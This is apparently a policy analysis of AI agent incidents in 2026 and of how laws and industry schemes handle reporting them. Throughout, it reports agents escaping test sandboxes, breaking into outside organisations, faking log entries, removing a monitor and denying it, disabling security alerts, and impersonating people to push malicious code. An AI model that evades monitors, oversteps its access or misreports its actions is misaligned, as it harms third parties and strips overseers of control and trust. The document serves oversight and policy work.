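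Irregular had also run the Gemini tests that Google confirmed in September. It is unclear from the press account whether the same fault was responsible, but by early August any Irregular customer had good reason to check its own records. If a notice names the supplier, after giving it a chance to respond, other developers know where to look first.

Anthropic's July review covered hacking tests and probably left out ordinary web tasks. By the time Anthropic published the results, a model had already filed visa forms in May and sent the Philadelphia tip during such tasks. Anthropic disclosed these cases in October, when it reported on unintended actions more generally.

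On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed another case from the summer. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The model was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.

OpenAI also widened its search, and on 25 September it reported that its agents had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise.

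Outsiders were also searching. On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported a failed attempt to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Three days later, the lab told the Canadian government about crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts on the national archives' site on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce found these similar to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them to the company. Outsiders can find such traces without a developer's permission, but they usually need the developer's records to confirm whose agent left them.

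This searching makes trends hard to interpret. The number of known incidents rose sharply between July and October, but many had happened in April, May and June. The TechRadar writer thinks the true total is probably over 80. A developer that searches thoroughly will, at least for a while, look worse on such a count than one that has not searched.

### What investors learned

OpenAI's public statements about the breach gave investors little basis for estimating its cost. In July the company wrote that stricter controls would slow its research. In August it described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving figures. Delays matter to investors because a developer's income depends on releasing new models. OpenAI could have given a range for the delay without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

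Investors also want to know about possible lawsuits, the subject on which a company's lawyers are likely to be most cautious. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Schneier has already asked why US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking.

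Anthropic faced the same tension in October, when it disclosed the police tip and the visa forms and filed for a stock market listing. A company that plans to sell shares has to describe its risks to buyers. Buyers would learn less from a general warning that AI agents may behave unexpectedly than from the number of incidents, how long the company took to find them and what it has since corrected.

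Researchers can check what companies tell investors by comparing known incidents with the companies' securities filings. This works only for companies that file, so it would miss a private developer's incidents, however serious. If a filing doesn't mention an incident, the company may have hidden it, judged it too small to affect its finances, or not yet discovered it.

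## Reporting to regulators under the new AI laws

Developers have some freedom over what they tell investors and the public, but new laws require them to report certain incidents to governments. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rule for general-purpose models. However, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to them, and New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in almost the same way.

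### What developers must report

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the state can't fine them under these provisions for failing to do so.

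The three laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". According to the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of four events qualifies:

- **Weights.** Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
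- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

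The EU reporting rule covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that adds reporting deadlines, and OpenAI has signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

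| Law | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same definition | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
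| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | State emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2029 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

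In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York details come from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the companion to the Senate bill that the governor signed on 27 March. Most of the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, summarises the Illinois penalties.

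State reports can be short. A developer gives the date, its reasons for thinking the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the three laws requires the initial report to explain the cause or list corrections, although a developer may send an amended report later. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the developer's response.

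The penalties also differ greatly in size. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company that large would probably lose more from bad publicity than from the fine, so the fine alone gives it little reason to report a borderline case.

### Why California did not require a report on the breach

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It did not publicly explain how it applied each part of the law's definition of a reportable incident, but most of its reasoning is easy to infer.

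SB 53's reporting triggers for stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so neither trigger applies.

The catastrophe trigger fits the agents' conduct but not the size of the harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, two kinds of conduct listed in the definition. But the highest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the breach, $15 million, is 1.5 per cent of the $1 billion threshold, and investigation costs may not count as property damage. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, describes the law as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. That description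 does not support the reading that any resulting harm is enough once a model has done one of the listed things.

The committee's summary leaves out deception, the only reporting trigger that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. It is also the only trigger under which OpenAI might have had to report the breach, because METR and Redwood found that some agents had faked entries in the records of their own actions.

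KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking. A lawyer for the company could reply that attacking the test environment is a natural result of a hacking test, but that argument does not explain why an agent would fake its own records.

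OpenAI would have better arguments on the rest of the wording. The faked entries were small tests that were easy to spot, so they may not have been a serious attempt to defeat monitoring. Breaking into a server gets around a control, but it isn't necessarily deception. The statute also doesn't specify how much catastrophic risk must rise for the increase to be "material", or how a developer should measure it. Whether the trigger was met is therefore arguable, and officials had reasonable grounds to decide that it wasn't. However, Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the faked entries, so he may not have considered them.

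Two smaller events at OpenAI may fit the trigger better. According to The Vanguard USA, the company disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor from a user's code and then denied it when the user asked. In the other case, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it had carried over an old instruction not to message the team on Slack. Both events were internal and happened during coding tasks, not tests of deception. If the user in the Astra case worked for OpenAI, the agent deceived its developer about monitoring, and the main remaining test is whether this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Removing one monitor from one program probably didn't. Still, the definition can produce odd results, since an agent's lie about a code change could come closer to the threshold than an attack on 41 of another company's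 servers.

### Who decides whether an incident qualifies

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets the definition. If it decides that the incident does not, the state may not receive the information it needs to check that decision. California could check in this case because both companies had published accounts of what happened. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

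The law also gives regulators other sources of information. Members of the public can report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that their company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary could include an event like the breach even if it doesn't qualify as an incident, but only if the developer's assessment covers it.

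A developer can also break SB 53 even if it reports everything it is required to. It must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Mission Local reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. He could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework even if it had no duty to report the breach.

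The public will see little of what developers do report. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but these may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. If every developer judges its incidents as OpenAI and the state judged the Hugging Face breach, the summary may cover very few incidents. Because there are so few large developers, the office may also struggle to describe even one incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

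### How New York and Illinois would treat the breach

The RAISE Act was not in force in July 2026. If the same breach happened in 2027, New York would most likely treat it as California did, because its definition of a critical safety incident uses the same words. The two laws differ mainly in when the reporting period begins. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report after it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay its report by waiting for a formal finding. This rule doesn't change how severe an incident must be, so it wouldn't require a developer to report that its agents had breached another company without hurting anyone, even if the developer was certain of the breach.

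An earlier version of the New York law, repealed before it took effect, would probably have covered the breach. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting without a user's request (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*) and a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls (National Law Review). The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm (San Francisco Public Press, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). OpenAI's agents acted without instructions and defeated several technical controls, and it would have been hard to deny that their successful attack on another company was evidence of higher risk.

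New York's new office can still extend reporting without waiting for the legislature. The amended act lets it write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether this power covers events that are not critical safety incidents. In California, a department recommends updates to some of the law's definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers. Any change to which incidents count would have to come from the legislature.

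Illinois copied the definition too, in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. That was the day after OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server, and five days before those agents entered Hugging Face. Pritzker criticised Congress for not passing similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reports. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. An auditor could check whether a company was right not to report an event.

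### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI. GovAI's summary does not give the notice's contents or date, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI believed it was legally required to report the breach or did so as a precaution. KQED reports that the company also told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

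The EU code fits the breach much better than the state laws do. Its deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach expressly covers cyberattacks and applies once a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused one. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so on this reading its first report was due by 25 July.

A developer could still dispute parts of this. The Act's own definition does not mention cyberattacks, so someone would have to show that the breach caused one of the harms it lists, such as serious harm to property. The Act's duties also generally apply only once a company places a model on the EU market. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other model involved was an internal prototype it never meant to release. If an agent built only on such a prototype had carried out the attack, the duty to report would have been less clear,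 even though the victim would have suffered the same harm.

A report to the EU does not guarantee that anyone else will learn from the incident. GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI could have reported an earlier event. On 27 June, responders to an alert found agents using a shared server to get into other parts of its research network. The agents had already crossed a security boundary, but nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed, which made the event a near miss compared with what happened two weeks later.

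The state laws would not have required the developer to report the alert. Nobody was hurt, there was no catastrophic damage, and the staff had no evidence that day that the agents were deceiving anyone. The "reasonable belief" rule in New York and Illinois would not have changed this, because it applies only if the developer believes that a critical safety incident *has occurred*, not that one may soon happen. The 24-hour rule covers future harm, but only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

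The EU would probably not have required a separate report either, since its definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. But under the code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include patterns from its monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach should therefore have covered the June alert, but only after the breach.

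The compromise that responders discovered on 5 July is harder to classify. Agents had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own servers, which could still be a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the EU code. If so, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The three states would not have required a report unless someone could show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

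The deadlines matter too. This table shows when a report would have been due if each event had qualified:

| Event | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Server compromise discovered, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

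If California had set a lower reporting threshold but kept its current deadline, it might not have received OpenAI's report on the June alert until the second day of the attack. A near-miss rule needs a short deadline for events that may still be developing.

A faster report alone would not have stopped the agents. Under SB 53's reporting section, the Office of Emergency Services reviews reports and may pass them on, but the section does not empower it to order a developer to halt a run. The duty to report might have helped more inside OpenAI. If staff had been required to decide within 72 hours whether to report the alert, they would probably have needed to involve a lawyer and a senior manager. That could have alerted the leaders to the message board before they restarted the evaluations.

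### The federal position

The federal government has asked for wider reporting than the states but has done less to make it binding. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer notes that the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, which the voluntary October practices on control incidents largely leave out.

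Before developers can use the process, Michael will have to settle which events count, who receives the report and who else may see it, among other details that the state laws already specify. A requirement to report "immediately" is nominally stricter than a 72-hour deadline, but a company can't know whether it has complied until someone specifies when the reporting time starts. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still "building the machinery" for incident reporting.

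Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. It would require the companies that supply the most AI to the Pentagon to report, within 72 hours, any security incident that seriously threatens national security. The bill had gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee and was not yet law when The Vanguard USA reported on it. It would not cover developers that sell little to the Pentagon, or many incidents at those that sell a lot. For example, it would be very unlikely to cover Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

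Federal rules could eventually replace separate state reports. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept only a federal document that also requires independent audits. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard violates the state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore gain legal force for the companies that opt in, if a state designated it.

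### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that regulators have limited time. Suppose ten developers each run 50,000 agent tests a month, and in 1 per cent of them an agent tries to reach a blocked address. If developers had to report every attempt, the regulator would get 5,000 reports a month. At an hour each, reading them would occupy about 31 full-time staff. If five of the reports concerned something serious, the staff would read about 1,000 reports for each serious one and would probably start to skim.

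Early reports are often wrong. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face initially misunderstood why the agents had attacked, and a regulator that acted on their first accounts might have told other developers to hide their test answers better. A developer that must report within 72 hours may also have its lawyers draft a vague statement while its engineers are still trying to contain the incident. The state laws reduce this problem by letting developers amend their reports, but a company may still worry that a plaintiff will later compare the two versions.

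Compliance costs matter most for smaller companies. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this could create a "moat" around established companies because newer ones would need more staff and technology to comply, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself told the governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not.

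This objection is weaker for reporting than for monitoring. A developer that already monitors its agents and investigates serious alerts needs only a little more time to send a short report. Monitoring takes much more work, but without it a company has little to report. Anthropic's models breached three organisations from April onwards, but the company discovered this only in July, so the state would have received no report of the breaches in the spring even under a rule that covered every minor event.

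The case for a lower reporting threshold depends on patterns that no single company can see. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. For example, Anthropic and Meta each found that a model had escaped from a test environment run by Irregular, for the same reason. A regulator with a short report from each company could have warned Irregular's other customers, who instead learned of the problem from public statements. A threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage would not have required either company to report.

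With high thresholds, a regulator also gets little practice handling reports. If the first report it receives concerns a catastrophe, its staff will be learning the process during the emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences reports to California will have, and a regulator would have to settle this before asking for many more reports.

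Supporters of broader reporting rules disagree about how to expand them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, are more concerned with who has to report. They argue that a threshold based on computing power misses the risks of agents, which depend more on how freely the agents act, where people use them and which tools they have. They also point out that the developer of a model with published weights often can't see what happens to it, so the companies that deploy it have to report too. As an example of the danger, they cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration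 of a self-spreading program that ran on freely available models.

A threshold based on what an agent does would avoid much of the workload without waiting for someone to get hurt. A regulator could require a prompt report whenever an agent, without instructions, takes control of a system or uses credentials outside its task, and a monthly count of blocked attempts. The compromise of 5 July and the June alert would then each need a prompt report, the latter once staff knew that agents had moved into other parts of the network. An ordinary blocked request would only add to the monthly count. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model had reached real organisations. At that rate, the 500,000 monthly tests in the example above would produce about 21 reports, few enough for a single analyst to spend more than seven hours on each. The true number would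 be higher because the rule would also cover systems inside the developer's own network, but it would have to be more than 200 times as high to reach the 5,000 reports that make the high threshold look necessary.

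## Sharing near misses between developers

A regulator may have good reasons to keep a near-miss report confidential, but other developers with the same weakness then learn nothing from it. Many developers use the same outside testers, similar software and similar training methods, so a near miss at one company is often a warning to the rest. Developers now get such warnings mainly through a private agreement among six companies and public lists that outsiders keep.

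### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that launched in July 2023. In testimony in June 2026, its executive director named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year defining its scope with the members' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

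- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell one another who the attackers may be and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

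A near miss with an agent doesn't fit these categories well. When an agent escapes a test, nobody has attacked the model. A member could report that its model is now capable of escaping, but the more useful lesson may be about a fault in the company's own work, such as a badly configured server or a run that nobody was watching. The agreement may cover such faults anyway, but its full text is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a forum comment, says it is unclear how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all".

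Little is public about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A web commentary headed *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a more specific use, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the outputs.

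All three companies lose money when a rival copies their models, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. A company that reports a near miss, however, embarrasses itself and helps its competitors. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. One advantage of private sharing, noted in the forum comment, is that a company's lawyers and press staff may let other developers see something they would not let the public see.

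The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Such a centre would mostly deal with attacks, as the Forum does. The voluntary reports under the October 2026 practices do cover control near misses, but other developers benefit only if NIST and the NSA pass the lessons on.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

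METR compiled the best-known public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for a May 2026 report. The list initially contained 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR calls them all incidents, although many did no harm.

| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 | The most interesting ones from a quick review of its cheating cases; it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
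| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for cases, and METR kept every individual case with enough detail: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI post |
| Companies that took part in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR left out tests designed to make a model misbehave. It graded the rest on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from an agent that stays within its task to one that resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

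Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the cases within each tier. It scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the cases come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model was partly grading itself. A grader from another developer would have been better, although a biased score could only move a case within its tier.

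Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases. This is encouraging, but a case in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe cases.

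The catalogue is useful for seeing what kinds of things agents do but unreliable for judging which developer has the most trouble. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases because it describes such behaviour at length in its system cards. None came from Google or Meta, which reflects what those companies publish more than how their models behave.

The catalogue also can't show how common the behaviour is. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models got past monitors and guardrails. Most of these events were not public and had caused no known harm. The companies may have counted much smaller events than METR did, so their figure doesn't necessarily contradict METR's.

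OpenAI gave a similar warning about frequency when it published six more cases in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under the framework it announced at the same time, any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide. OpenAI can now publish a case before it has fixed the behaviour. Previously, it often waited until it had several cases to report together, so a competitor with the same problem had to wait for the report too.

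Outsiders can also find cases that no developer has reported. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists agent activity that researchers have noticed on the public internet. An October 2026 entry describes benchmark runs in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions, with no confirmed success. The developers of these models are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, so its agreement would not have covered them.

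### Two accounts of the same test

On the same day in November 2026, the AI testing company Trajectory Labs and the research organisation Epoch AI published separate accounts of the same events. Trajectory had been studying what agents do when a task is impossible. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory asked agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and told them never to stop or give up. It did not tell them to attack anything.

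On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrator credentials and private test records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted and 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory discovered this by reading the agents' transcripts and warned Epoch the next morning.

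The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory blocked that route, but an agent found another. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests knowing the agents would have internet access, and the agents attacked its site again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that nobody accessed private data in any of the three events.

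Each organisation had evidence that the other lacked. Epoch could count the requests and check whether it had lost any data, but it could not tell from its server records who had sent the agents or what their instructions were. Epoch did not independently verify which models were involved, so the identification of Google's Gemini 4 Argon relies on Trajectory's account. If Epoch alone had published, readers would have learned that agents had attacked a website, but little about how another developer could prevent the same thing.

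Trajectory could explain the cause. It had combined an impossible task with an instruction never to give up. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks had already featured in other cases, including the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task unsolvable by giving its target the wrong address. It then looked for other ways to reach the target and got into real systems. Three organisations had therefore run into much the same problem, a pattern that is easier to recognise when all of them publish.

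Trajectory also reported mistakes that Epoch could not have seen. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory admitted it had not asked Epoch's permission and had too few safeguards. Neely (2026), *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, reports that oversight had also lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. But if Trajectory alone had published, readers would have had to trust the company that caused the trouble that the victim had lost nothing.

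Even after a developer publishes a lesson, other testers may repeat the mistake unless they add the lesson to their own checklists. In August, OpenAI described in detail a weakness that had let its agents use a shared store of software packages as a message board that summer. Trajectory's agents used a shared package store in much the same way during tests two months later.

Epoch proposed that companies running such tests should, at minimum, get informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the test and report fully afterwards. Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking. But isolation must not depend on a control that the agent can reach. In Trajectory's own isolated runs, the agents tried to switch off a fake control that appeared to block the network, and they succeeded in all three complete runs.

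Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it was certain that the other would publish. This is plausible, but that incentive exists only when an affected party notices the event and wants to talk about it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed. When a near miss stays inside a developer's own network, no other organisation sees it, so disclosure depends on the developer wanting to report it.

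### How aviation collects near misses

Since the 1970s, aviation has collected reports of events that only the people involved may know about. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

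The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send in reports. Analysts read each one for urgent hazards and may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, date-stamped as proof of submission. Some of the anonymized reports go into a public database.

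Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use their reports to take action against them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will also waive the fine or suspension, provided that the reporter:

- sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it
- broke the rule inadvertently
- has not had another FAA violation in the previous five years.

This is a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report an event promptly and candidly. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it may find that the pilot broke an aviation rule.

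NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to the FAA and others who can act, such as an airport with a confusing sign or the maker of a faulty part. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with lessons from recent reports, so that a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that reporters trust it. It is much harder to show how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and collision warnings have all improved over the same period. The reports also can't show how often a hazard occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Apart from duplicates, 500 reports of a hazard mean only that it probably occurred at least 500 times. If the number of reports doubles, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more worried that somebody else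 would report them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident systems in aviation and similar fields support both reviews of single cases and analysis of many cases together. Voluntary reports are much better suited to reviews of single cases.

Collecting data also does no good if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times over the previous three years or so. These encounters were already in the records before the collision, but the helicopter route had stayed open.

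### How far the comparison holds

Removing names from a report protects an AI developer much less than it protects a pilot, who is one of hundreds of thousands. Four companies took part in the assessment behind METR's catalogue, so a reader guessing at random which one supplied an anonymous case would have a one in four chance of being right. A detail about the model or the test could easily identify the company. If OpenAI had anonymously reported the takeover of its package server in July, its competitors would probably have guessed the source within weeks.

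Anonymity could still protect individual employees, since large developers have thousands of them. A member of the OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in May could have reported it anonymously to an outside body, which could then have asked the company about it. This works less well when only a handful of people know about an event, because their manager can guess who reported it.

To protect the companies themselves, a sharing scheme needs rules about what recipients may do with a report. Members could agree, for example, to use one another's near misses only for safety work and not to quote them in marketing. A company that broke the agreement would stop receiving reports, so it would have a reason to comply even if nobody could take it to court.

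Some AI reports would also be more dangerous than anything a pilot is likely to send. A working jailbreak or a way out of a test environment is useful to an attacker, and a leak from one member would expose all of them. But developers can often share the lesson without the method. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for a hacking test without realising that it matched a real domain. The test also had internet access, and in a handful of runs the model tried to get into the real company's systems. Other testers only need to know that they should check invented names and cut off internet access, which doesn't help an attacker.

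A developer can write two versions of a report. The short version gives the conditions, the failed safeguard and the correction, and goes to every member. The longer version adds the method and goes only to those who need it to test a fix. Some details are not the developer's to share. According to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*, Sam Altman has said that when OpenAI's agents find vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, it is up to those companies to decide whether to disclose them. OpenAI could still share its own part in the event without describing the other company's flaw.

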